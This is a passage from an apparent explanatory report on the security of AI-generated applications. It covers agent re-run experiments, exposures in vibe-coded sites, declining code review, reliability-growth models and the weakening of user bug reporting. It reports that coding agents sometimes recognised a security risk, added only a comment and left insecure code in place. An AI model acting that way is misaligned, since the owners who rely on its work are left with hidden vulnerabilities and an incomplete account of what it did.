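Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different request, model or set-up would have prevented the flaws. They chose 70 vulnerabilities and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again and checked by hand whether the flaw came back. Each of eight set-ups attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

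| Set-up | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent also receives a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request contains detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
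| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, although the phrase doesn't mention security. The detailed technical request nearly doubled it. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents followed detailed requests literally and used less of their own judgement. If so, a programmer who specifies everything except security may get a worse result than an owner who asks for a booking page in one sentence. Differences of two or three points, as with the self-review request, could easily be due to chance.

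The baseline rate of 25.7% doesn't mean that newer agents avoid three-quarters of such flaws, because the researchers picked mistakes that an agent was known to have made once. Even that agent might have avoided some of them on a second attempt, since agents are inconsistent. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical runs did not all give the same result.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent's record of its work showed that it had recognised the risk. It often added a warning or comment but left the insecure code in place. An owner who doesn't read the code will probably miss such a comment.

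### How far to trust the audit

The audit is good evidence that these AI-generated applications are insecure, but it has no matched group of applications written by people, so it can't show whether an amateur working without AI would have done better. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, in which broken access control affects 3.74% of applications, against 64% in their own sample. They warn against a direct comparison, because the two datasets cover different software and were produced by different methods. The audit's method, which used four AI auditors and a probe of the live site, might also find many flaws in small websites written by people.

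The 91% figure is more likely to be too low than too high for applications of this kind, even though the auditors were AI agents. The two researchers confirmed every flaw in the final count, which limits false alarms. However, some flaws may be missing from the count. Claude Code had often written the applications it audited, so it may have overlooked the same kinds of flaws in both roles. The researchers could not recover flaws that no auditor had reported, and they did not review the 838 candidates that the validation agent had rejected.

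The estimate of missed flaws is weak because it rests on only 20 projects. Two outside security researchers examined them without seeing the audit's results and found nothing the AI auditors had overlooked. Under the rule of three, an event that never occurs in *n* trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, so Deng and colleagues infer a miss rate below 3/20, or 15%. If one project in seven contained an overlooked flaw, a sample of 20 would still include no such projects about 5% of the time.

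But the calculation treats each project as one trial, so the 15% is a limit on the share of projects in which a human reviewer would spot something new. The share of individual flaws that the audit missed could be different. The calculation also doesn't account for flaws that both people and machines overlook. In a second check, the auditors found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application, but practice flaws with public write-ups are probably easier to find than flaws in an unfamiliar program.

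The sample also leaves out private code and projects built with other agents. The main results held when the researchers analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The audit doesn't show whether anyone had noticed these flaws before. People who found flaws in a few other applications have published accounts that include dates.

The fullest account concerns CVE-2025-48757, the inadequate database rules in sites built with Lovable. The visitor's browser queries these sites' databases directly, using a key that anyone can read. Only the rules, known as row-level security, prevent a visitor from changing the query to retrieve the whole table. Palmer's advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) gives an example of a suitable rule, which lets users read only rows that carry their own user ID.

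*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that on 20 March 2025 Palmer altered a query on Linkable, a site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and received the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, posted the finding publicly, and Lovable denied that there was a problem. The next day he and a colleague scanned the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

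Lovable acknowledged Palmer's email on 24 March but did not reply again. On 14 April an engineer at another company independently found the same flaw and described extracting people's home addresses and debt amounts. Ten days later Lovable released a security scan, but it checked only whether a database had any rules, not whether they were right. In late May, Palmer could still read Linkable's data without logging in, and he added a record marked as paid without paying. He published the CVE record on 29 May, 70 days after he first discovered the flaw, with no fixed version available.

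Lovable disputes the record. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the company says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may be a fair reading of the contract, but many customers chose Lovable because they can't write code, so they can't check database rules either.

Similar exposures were still common in 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field, working with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, the database service Lovable connects to most often. On the first visit, 24,664 projects (71%) sent database records to a browser that had not logged in. Many of these records, such as product lists, may be meant to be public, so 71% is not the share of projects with a flaw. More worryingly,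 records from 7,403 projects (21%) contained email addresses, though some may be public contact details.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, fixed the same kind of flaw much faster. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. Within minutes, the security company Wiz found the database key in the site's public code and saw that no row-level rules restricted what the key could access. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. Outsiders could also edit any post.

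Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January 2026, and the last fix was in place just over three hours later, at 01:00. The fixes took four rounds because Wiz kept finding more open tables and, after the second round, found that outsiders could still change posts. Wiz sells security products and gains from publicizing flaws, but a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the misconfiguration independently. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had seen the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

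Sometimes a wrong sharing setting exposes an application even though its code is sound. Popular AI (2026), in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*, reports that the security firm Claroc found many live applications made with Grok's Build mode that anyone could open without signing in. Most looked harmless, but one contained a clinical briefing on an intensive-care patient.

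In the Lovable and Moltbook cases, people with security knowledge found the flaw by looking for it. None of the accounts mentions a complaint from an ordinary user. Moltbook was famous that week, which helps explain why two researchers examined it at almost the same time. Neither would be likely to examine a little-known application, such as a guesthouse's booking site.

### When professionals review the code

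*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they enter the main program. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the firm labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

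Reversions (changes that cancel an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all the firm's pull requests, though they should have risen if the extra code had been full of obvious faults. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Reversions remained a nearly constant share of the firm's pull requests, but the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies almost three times as many reversions as before. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests per developer. The researchers had no records showing whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

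For security, the more serious limitation is that people revert a change only after somebody notices the harm. If a developer had merged the guesthouse's calendar code, the first crash might have led to a reversion the same day, but the page without the ownership check would have stayed because it works. Teams also often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and a vulnerability may be found years after anyone would think of reverting. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They did not search the firm's code for vulnerabilities, so their results don't contradict the 91% figure.

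The firm's developers, unlike a vibe coder, had other people reviewing their code, but that review was declining. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes.

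Other projects also show signs of reduced human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

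Suppose that one change in a hundred contains a vulnerability, and that reviewers catch half of the vulnerabilities in changes they comment on and none in changes they approve without comment. If they comment on 39% of 1,000 changes, they miss about 8 of 10 vulnerabilities. If they comment on 21% of 3,100 changes, they miss about 28 of 31. The number missed rises about 3.4-fold, mostly because there are more changes and only slightly because reviewers comment on a smaller share of them.

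The calculation leaves out AI review, which could catch many of the rest. In the tests described earlier, models detected most of the flaws in their own code when asked, but it is unclear how well automated reviewers do on ordinary code changes, most of which have no flaw.

On these assumptions, human review was never very good at catching flaws, and it can't by itself explain why a professional team's code would be much safer than a vibe coder's. Professional teams also have tests, shared login code that has been used for years, and colleagues who can fix reported flaws. The guesthouse owner puts each new page online himself, and if it has a flaw, the first outsider to examine it may be an attacker.

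## How use brings defects to light

When nobody reads a program's code closely, its users are the people most likely to come across its defects. Software reliability engineers have a simple model of this process, which estimates how much use a program needs before failures become rare.

### How long one defect survives

The defect in the guesthouse's booking site causes a failure once in every hundred hours of use, on average. Engineers write this failure rate as λ (lambda), so here λ is 0.01 per hour. The chance that the defect causes no failure is 99% in any one hour, 0.99 × 0.99 over two hours, and 0.99 raised to the power t over t hours. For small rates this is almost exactly exp(−λt), which means about 2.718 raised to the power −λt.

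After 100 hours, the chance that nobody has run into the defect is exp(−1), or 37%. After 300 hours it is 5%. The guesthouse's site, with five hours of use a month, takes five years to reach 300 hours. A booking service with 10,000 hours of use a month would reach 300 hours in about a day.

The formula works fairly well for small programs. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), a page of posts by the software researcher Derek Jones, tests programs of around 500 lines that coding agents wrote to one specification. The gaps between one program's wrong answers over a million random inputs came close to the pattern a constant failure rate would produce. Jones could also describe the gaps with a mixture of two failure rates, with a wrong answer about every 482 inputs for a tenth of the inputs and about every 2,735 for the rest. He expects larger programs with many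 functions to need much more complicated models.

### A limit for the whole program

If maintainers fix every defect the first time it causes a failure, a defect that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of exp(−λt) of remaining in the program after t hours of use. Its average contribution to the program's failure rate at that point is therefore λ × exp(−λt). The table shows the result after 1,000 hours.

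| How often the defect causes a failure | Chance it is still there | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| Once in 100 hours | 0.005% | One failure per 2.2 million hours |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 37% | One failure per 2,718 hours |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 90% | One failure per 11,000 hours |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 99% | One failure per 101,000 hours |

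After a program has run for a time t, the common defects are gone, and the very rare ones seldom cause failures. The defects that add most to the failure rate are those that cause a failure about once in time t. A defect that causes failures at rate λ contributes λ × exp(−λt) on average, which is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(2.718t). A program that started with N defects therefore has an average failure rate of at most N/(2.718t).

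Bishop and Bloomfield published this upper limit, or bound, in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996). It requires an estimate of the number of defects but no record of failures, so an engineer can calculate it on the day of release. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets out four assumptions: maintainers correct each defect as soon as it causes a failure, a correction does not change how often the other defects cause failures, the pattern of use stays the same, and no two defects cause the same failure.

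The bound applies to an average, and an individual program may do better or worse. If a program has a single defect with the worst-case failure rate, there is a 37% chance that it still fails about once every t hours and a 63% chance that it never fails again. With 50 such defects, about 18 would remain on average, and rarely more than 25. Bishop and Bloomfield also calculate that a program that began with one defect and has run for a year has at least a 75% chance of running a second year without failures, given the same amount of use. If it began with five defects, that minimum falls to 24%.

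### Why large programs improve slowly

Brady, Anderson and Ball argue in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that the failure rate of a large program after t hours of use falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Apart from the size of k, that is the slowest improvement the bound permits. A program whose defects each caused a failure about once in 100 hours would improve much faster, because almost none of them would survive 1,000 hours of use.

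Defects differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Suppose a program has as many defects that cause a failure once in 1,000 hours as defects that cause one once in 10,000, and so on through every tenfold step. After 1,000 hours of use, the defects that cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours account for most of the failures. After 10,000 hours, most of those defects have been removed, and the next group causes most of the failures. That group is just as large, but each defect in it causes failures a tenth as often, so ten times the use cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Each tenfold increase in use leads to the removal of the same number of defects, so finding one more takes more and more use.

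In symbols, the number of defects with rates near λ is proportional to k/λ, and adding up λ × (k/λ) × exp(−λt) over all rates gives a failure rate of k/t. Brady and colleagues reach the result more generally, from the fact that maintainers remove defects as fast as failures reveal them. They prove that the failure rate multiplied by t can't exceed the initial number of defects, then argue that this product stays nearly constant in a large system. The argument allows the constant to be close to zero, as it would be for a program with identical defects. For real systems, they rely on data from IBM and the observation that large programs are hard to debug.

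Edward Adams of IBM published those data in 1984. They come from faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that Adams's study is one of the few public ones that include usage, because IBM charged customers by machine use. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces Adams's figures for nine major products. The averages were as follows:

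| Average time for one defect to cause a failure | Share of defects fixed | Share of failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups of defects accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most common groups accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products, although they ranged from an operating system to a compiler. IBM learned of the defects that cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use only because many customers ran the same program, and their combined use quickly added up to thousands of years.

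With Adams's distribution, the survival formula predicts slow improvement. A program with 100 such defects would fail about once in 3 years after 10 years of total use, once in 10 years after 100 years of use, and once in 50 years after 1,000 years of use. Ten times the use cuts the failure rate by a factor of three at first and five later, compared with a factor of ten under k/t. After 1,000 years of use, the bound is one failure per 27 years, so by then it overstates the failure rate by a factor of only about two. Brady and colleagues find that Adams's data fit k/t best among the rarest defects, where the groups become more equal in size.

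Other data show the same diminishing returns. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined test records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Cobb and Mills conclude that developers should test a program the way people will use it, because the few defects that cause most failures will then turn up first. This makes sense for reliability but is risky for security, since an attacker can look for flaws in the parts that nobody uses.

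### The same hours spread over a thousand programs

Suppose a program started with 50 defects and has had 1,000,000 hours of use. Its failure rate is at most 50/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure per 54,000 hours. Now suppose 1,000 programs, each starting with 50 defects, share the same total hours equally. Each program gets 1,000 hours of use, so its failure rate is at most about one failure per 54 hours. At these maximum rates, another million hours of use would produce about 18 failures in the single program and about 18,000 across the thousand.

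The difference arises because the same users now have 50,000 defects to find instead of 50. Small programs usually have fewer defects than large ones, which improves the bound. With five defects each, it would be one failure per 540 hours. These figures are worst cases. A small program may also have too few defects for the k/t pattern to hold, so some of the thousand would run perfectly and others would fail every day. Showing whether people are spreading their use more thinly would require evidence about how they use software.

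When programs share a component, all of their use still helps to reveal its defects. If all thousand include the same login package, that package benefits from the full million hours of use, provided that reports of its failures reach its maintainers. This is an advantage of the standard booking service that the guesthouse owner decided against. Known vulnerabilities in third-party packages also reflect this advantage, because people have at least found them, while a login page that an agent wrote for one site may have flaws that nobody has found.

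Separately written programs may share defects too. In the experiment that Jones analysed, 14 of 59 programs each gave wrong answers for exactly 421 of the million inputs. When he ran two of the 14 on other sets of inputs, their counts of wrong answers differed by at most two, so their mistakes were probably similar but not identical. A thousand generated booking sites might therefore have far fewer than 50,000 distinct defects. Their owners benefit from this only if somebody who finds a defect in one site tells the other owners, who have no reason to know of each other. An attacker who finds a flaw in one site can try it on the rest.

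Fewer users also exercise less of a program. Anderson notes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. If three receptionists use a program for 1,000 hours and always click the same buttons, they will find fewer defects than 1,000 strangers who use it for an hour each.

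### Failures that nobody reports

The discussion so far has assumed that every failure leads to a repair, but in practice many users reload the page, try another browser or give up. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this with a parameter d, the number of failures that occur before somebody corrects the defect. In t hours of use, a program then loses only as many defects as it would in t/d hours if every failure led to a repair.

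If users report a fraction r of failures, and each report leads to a repair, d is 1/r. The chance that a defect survives becomes exp(−rλt), and the bound becomes N/(2.718rt). A tenfold drop in reporting therefore has the same effect as a tenfold drop in use. For the single program with 1,000,000 hours of use, the bound is one failure per 5,400 hours if users report one failure in ten, and one per 540 hours if they report one in a hundred.

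Maintainers, as well as users, can lower r. Anderson cites Adams's finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. For a program with thousands of customers, eight reports may take a few weeks to arrive. On the guesthouse's site, a defect that causes a failure once in a hundred hours of use would take more than 13 years to produce eight reports, even if guests reported every failure.

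The fraction also varies by defect. A guest who can't book a room has a reason to telephone, but one who pays two euros too much because of a rounding error may never notice. This makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. Cobb and Mills report that the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter had millions of users over six years and that nobody reported a failure. They credit its programmers' rigorous methods, and they may be right, but some failures may also have gone unreported, because a typist who sees a stray character will probably retype the line rather than write to IBM.

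### New code starts from zero

The hours of use in the formula count only for the code that was used. When an agent rewrites part of a program, the new part starts with zero hours. Brady and colleagues calculate a program's failure rate by adding up the contributions of its components, each with its own quality and amount of testing, and conclude that new code will account for most of the total.

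Suppose an agent rewrites a tenth of the program with 50 defects and a million hours of use. The rewrite removes any that remain of the tenth's five original defects and adds five new ones. The bound for the untouched nine-tenths is one failure per 60,000 hours. After 100 hours of use, the bound for the new tenth is one per 54 hours, so nearly all the risk of failure now comes from the new code. The new code needs about 125,000 hours of use before its bound matches that of the old code. If the owner regenerates the whole program every month, no part ever gets more than a month of use.

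A rewrite can keep one benefit of past use if the maintainers wrote an automatic test for each failure that users reported, because they can run those tests on the new code within minutes. Brady and colleagues make the same point about repeated automatic tests. A vibe coder who fixes errors by pasting error messages back to the agent may end up with no such tests.

Continuous additions also keep the failure rate from staying below a certain level. Suppose developers add ten defects a month and users report one failure in ten. The number of defects stays level only if users report ten failures a month, which requires them to experience a hundred. The number of failures will eventually triple if the team triples its output without improving its quality, or if users become a third as likely to report failures. The increase may take years, because many of the new defects will rarely cause failures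 and will accumulate unnoticed.

### How well the assumptions hold

Even when repairs are slow, use still makes a program more reliable as long as maintainers eventually respond, but the delay has an effect similar to less use. If nobody maintains the program, r is zero, and people can keep running into the same failures forever.

Changes in how people use a program do more damage to its reliability. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) plots field data from a commercial switching product whose reliability dropped suddenly after about five weeks of total use. Bishop suggests that the product may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point. He also analyses a program with three equal blocks of code, one that always runs and two alternatives. If testers send 99% of runs to one alternative and users then divide their runs evenly, the bound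 on the failure rate rises 17-fold, because the neglected block now runs 50 times as often and makes up a third of the code. The guesthouse's calendar code for 29 February is similarly neglected for four years at a time.

Sources disagree about how often repairs create new defects. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from earlier attempts to fix other failures. Brady and colleagues cite him for a much milder figure, that repairs are about 85% effective. Cobb and Mills were promoting a method that replaces debugging with proofs, which is a reason to prefer the milder figure. If 15% of repairs added a new defect, a program that began with 50 defects would need about 59 repairs, so the bound would change little. In Surikov's experiment with Claude models, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a new kind of scanner finding, which suggests that AI repairs may be in a similar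 range.

However, an average can hide a disastrous fix. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a single bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Bishop expects bad fixes and temporary changes in use to make the failure rate rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern, but he expects the bound to hold over longer periods. A program used for five hours a month may never run long enough for the bound to hold.

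One defect can also hide another. Jones describes an earlier study by Nagel and Skrivan in which one coding mistake caused about 80% of a program's wrong answers and another caused 16%. After the researchers corrected those two, other mistakes began to produce wrong answers. The same thing can happen when people paste error messages back to an AI agent, and fixing one error reveals another.

### Flaws that honest users never meet

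For the guesthouse's missing ownership check, λ is zero as long as guests click only their own links. The chance that the flaw survives is then exp(0), or 100%, no matter how much guests use the software or how good the reporting is.

Some vulnerabilities cause trouble for honest users. An integer overflow may crash the program when somebody uploads an unusually large file. A booking site that caches pages may show one guest another guest's booking. On a site open to SQL injection, a guest called O'Brien may get an error message because the database command treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. Complaints about such problems can lead a maintainer to the vulnerability, if the maintainer looks for the cause.

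Other flaws come to light only if an attacker or expert looks for them. Examples include the missing check, database rules that let anyone read a table, and secret keys in code that the browser downloads.

An attacker's behaviour amounts to a new pattern of use, but Bishop's method of adjusting the bound doesn't cover the missing check, because it assumes that a defect fails in proportion to how often the faulty code runs. The guesthouse's code runs every time a guest opens a booking, and a thief's request differs only in the number it contains. Bishop acknowledges that failures can become more common without the code running more often if harmful inputs become more common.

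The amount of ordinary use seems to have been a poor predictor of security, even for famous products. Anderson observed in the early 2000s that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If use alone exposed vulnerabilities, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more secure. He suggested that Linux made up the difference through better initial code and more effective testing. The comparison is rough because the number of reports also depends on how many researchers were looking.

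For flaws of this kind, t should therefore measure hours of hostile or expert search rather than hours of use, because a program can be used for a million hours without any attacker or expert searching it for flaws.

### When easier discovery helps both sides

Anything that makes flaws easier to find helps attackers as well as defenders. Anderson first argued in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that under the standard assumptions the two effects cancel exactly. He was writing about whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer, but the reasoning applies to any change in how hard flaws are to find.

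Suppose testers have searched a program for t hours, so an attacker finds a remaining flaw at a rate of K/t per hour (K plays the same role as k above). If the source code had been secret from the start, and this made every flaw five times harder to find, the testers' work would have been worth only t/5 hours, and five times as many easy flaws would remain. But the attacker would also work at a fifth of the speed, so the rate would be one-fifth of K/(t/5), which is still K/t. A product that needed 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures would need the same amount of testing with secret source code.

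Anderson's later paper lists the conditions for this result. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent of each other, people must find them at random, and maintainers must fix them as soon as they are found. He never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. He compares the result to a theorem in economics under which every well-run auction raises the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it directs attention to why they differ.

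Searching may not make the remaining vulnerabilities noticeably scarcer. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a product at a constant rate for years. Anderson considers such a rate consistent with very slow k/t improvement. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that the rate declined for the operating system OpenBSD, but a later analysis with more data showed that the decline began later and was slower than he had estimated.

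Attackers gain an advantage over defenders when they search little-used software for flaws while defenders wait for users to complain. Suppose a small site has five security flaws, and an expert has searched it for ten hours and fixed what she found. An attacker can then expect to find, on average, at most one flaw per 5.4 hours of searching. Now suppose a new tool makes searching a hundred times faster. If the expert had also used it for her ten hours, that limit would be unchanged. If only the attacker has it, the limit becomes one flaw about every three minutes. If the owner has never had the site searched because he expects visitors to report problems, all five flaws are still there for the attacker to find.

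Popular software has a milder form of this problem. Anderson notes that volunteers generally fix the failures that irritate them, so dull parts of a program get little attention. An attacker can concentrate on those parts, while defenders have to cover everything. In his extreme example, a system has a million bugs that each cause a failure once every billion hours. An attacker who searches for about 1,000 hours will find one bug. A defender who searches for a million hours will remove about 1,000, so there is only about a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

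A small program may have only a handful of vulnerabilities, so a defender who looks for them has a real chance of removing them all. But obscurity can also leave flaws undiscovered for a very long time and then suddenly stop protecting them. Anderson's example is the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for some 20 years with little attention from outside the payment industry. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology soon became largely ineffective.

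## Whether users still report what goes wrong

Users report a failure only if they run into it, know which program caused it and take the trouble to write. AI coding could make each of these less likely. A generated program may have so few users that nobody runs into its defects. If a coding agent chose the faulty library (a package of ready-made code that other programs include), the user may never have heard of it. A user may also ask an agent to work around the fault, and then have little reason to report it once the program works again.

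App-store data show that most new apps get little use. The evidence about libraries is more disputed, and the evidence about silent workarounds is only indirect.

### More apps but no more use

AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases after adoption.

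| What increased | Agents that work alongside the developer | All AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 26% | 50% |
| Releases (published versions) | 20% | 30% |

The combined figures also cover agents that work alone and tools that complete code as the developer types. Demirer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes.

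They then counted new apps in several large stores and measured how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. For Apple's store they used the number of ratings, because they could not see installs, and for the other two stores in the table they used downloads.

| Store | New apps per month | Total use of each month's new apps | Share with a very small audience |
|---|---|---|---|
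| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | Flat | Fewer than 10 ratings: from about 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Flat | Fewer than 100 downloads: a small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as it was before | Fewer than 10 downloads: from 18% to 31% |

If the number of apps doubles and their total use stays the same, the average app is used half as much, so its users take twice as long to run into each defect.

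Most apps had tiny audiences even before coding agents, so a change from 79% to 86% may look small. But 79% of 40,000 new apps a month is about 32,000 apps with fewer than ten ratings, and 86% of 100,000 is 86,000. By the same arithmetic, the number with at least ten ratings rises from 8,400 to 14,000, so some of the additional apps do find users. (This assumes that the 86% share, which comes from apps released in 2025, still held in April 2026.)

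Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat use and can't tell which is right. The new apps may be worse, because AI makes an app easier to write but developers still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before but compete for limited attention, since search rankings and word of mouth don't expand with the number of apps. Worse apps would be the more serious problem for security, because they would have more defects as well as fewer users to find them. The study also had barely a year of data from after coding agents became common, so users may not have found the new apps yet.

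The study uses ratings as a rough measure of how many people use an app, and it doesn't measure how many report problems. Many people never rate an app, so one with nine ratings may have hundreds of users. Still, an app that hardly anyone opens will produce almost no reports.

App stores also leave out websites, such as the guesthouse's, and the software that companies build for their own staff. In *who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, an online discussion, one participant describes a company that gave AI licences to only about 20 of its thousands of users but still ended up with hundreds of AI "agents". Most are already forgotten, some have become part of business processes, and the company has no good way of telling them apart. This is one person's account, but no app store would record these agents.

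A program with few users doesn't always have a low reporting rate. When Kevin Roose notices a failure in his lunch app, he can ask the agent to fix it, so he has good reason to act on it. The guesthouse's guests are strangers who can easily book somewhere else, so they may leave without reporting a problem.

### Questions that no longer reach the public

A generated program may have only ten users while the libraries inside it have millions, but the libraries' maintainers benefit from all that use only if they hear about failures. A programmer who chose a date library herself and found that it mishandled 29 February might read its documentation, ask about the problem on a public website or write to the maintainers. A guesthouse owner whose AI agent chose the library sees only that the calendar is broken, not which library caused the problem.

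Programmers now ask far fewer questions in public. *Can Open Source Survive AI?* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received over 3,700 questions in its first month in 2008 and fewer than 3,100 in December 2025. AI probably caused much of the decline. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of its release, ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25%.

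Questions on Stack Overflow can alert maintainers to a defect, though they aren't defect reports and many come from people who have misunderstood something. If forty people ask there why the same function returns the wrong date, a maintainer can see the pattern, but if they ask a chatbot instead, only the company that runs it can.

Koren and colleagues report that downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular library for styling web pages, rose while public questions about it declined. Its creator said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down nearly 80%. Tailwind is only one project, and its revenue may have fallen partly because customers can now ask an AI for things they used to buy.

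Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a library, because automated systems download packages too. The website Amplifying reports that daily downloads of OpenAI's coding agent Codex from npm, a package-distribution service, jumped from under a million to between 13 and 46 million for one week in spring 2026, then fell straight back. The site attributes the jump to automated traffic. A growing gap between downloads and questions could therefore reflect more automated downloads as well as users asking fewer questions.

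Koren's group later tested six coding models, according to an article quoted in *who cleans up after the vibe coding party*. Libraries that the models often recommended were downloaded much more, but they did not get the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The quoted passage gives no figures, so it is unclear how far engagement lagged behind downloads or how much of the increase in downloads came from automated traffic.

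### How easier use could shrink the supply

Many open-source libraries, whose code anyone can use for free, depend on attention from their users. Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what happens when agents come between those users and the maintainers. The model works as follows:

1. A developer pays the cost of building a library before knowing how good it will be. A few libraries turn out far better than the rest.
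2. The developer then decides whether to publish it, which has a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and maintenance.
3. Users choose among the published libraries, and better ones attract more users.
4. Each user who deals with the library directly brings the developer some reward, such as reputation, a job offer or a customer for paid support. The developer publishes only if the total reward covers the cost of publishing.
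5. Developers keep building libraries until the expected profit from publishing only just covers the cost of building. Building gets cheaper when there are more and better libraries to build on.

Suppose that 70% of users now work through an agent, which Koren and colleagues call vibe coding whether or not anyone reads the code. Agents make libraries easier to use, which makes new ones cheaper to build, by about 12% with the paper's preferred values. But people who work through an agent don't read the documentation, ask questions or learn who wrote the library, so Koren and colleagues assume they bring no reward. The average reward per user then falls by 70%, which the 12% saving can't make up for.

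The number of published libraries is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of publishing, so it also falls by 70%. With the same values, the model gives a 74% drop in the number of libraries developers build and a 5% drop in the average quality of those they publish. Quality falls because fewer attempts produce fewer excellent libraries. Users are about 36% worse off, even though each remaining library is easier to use.

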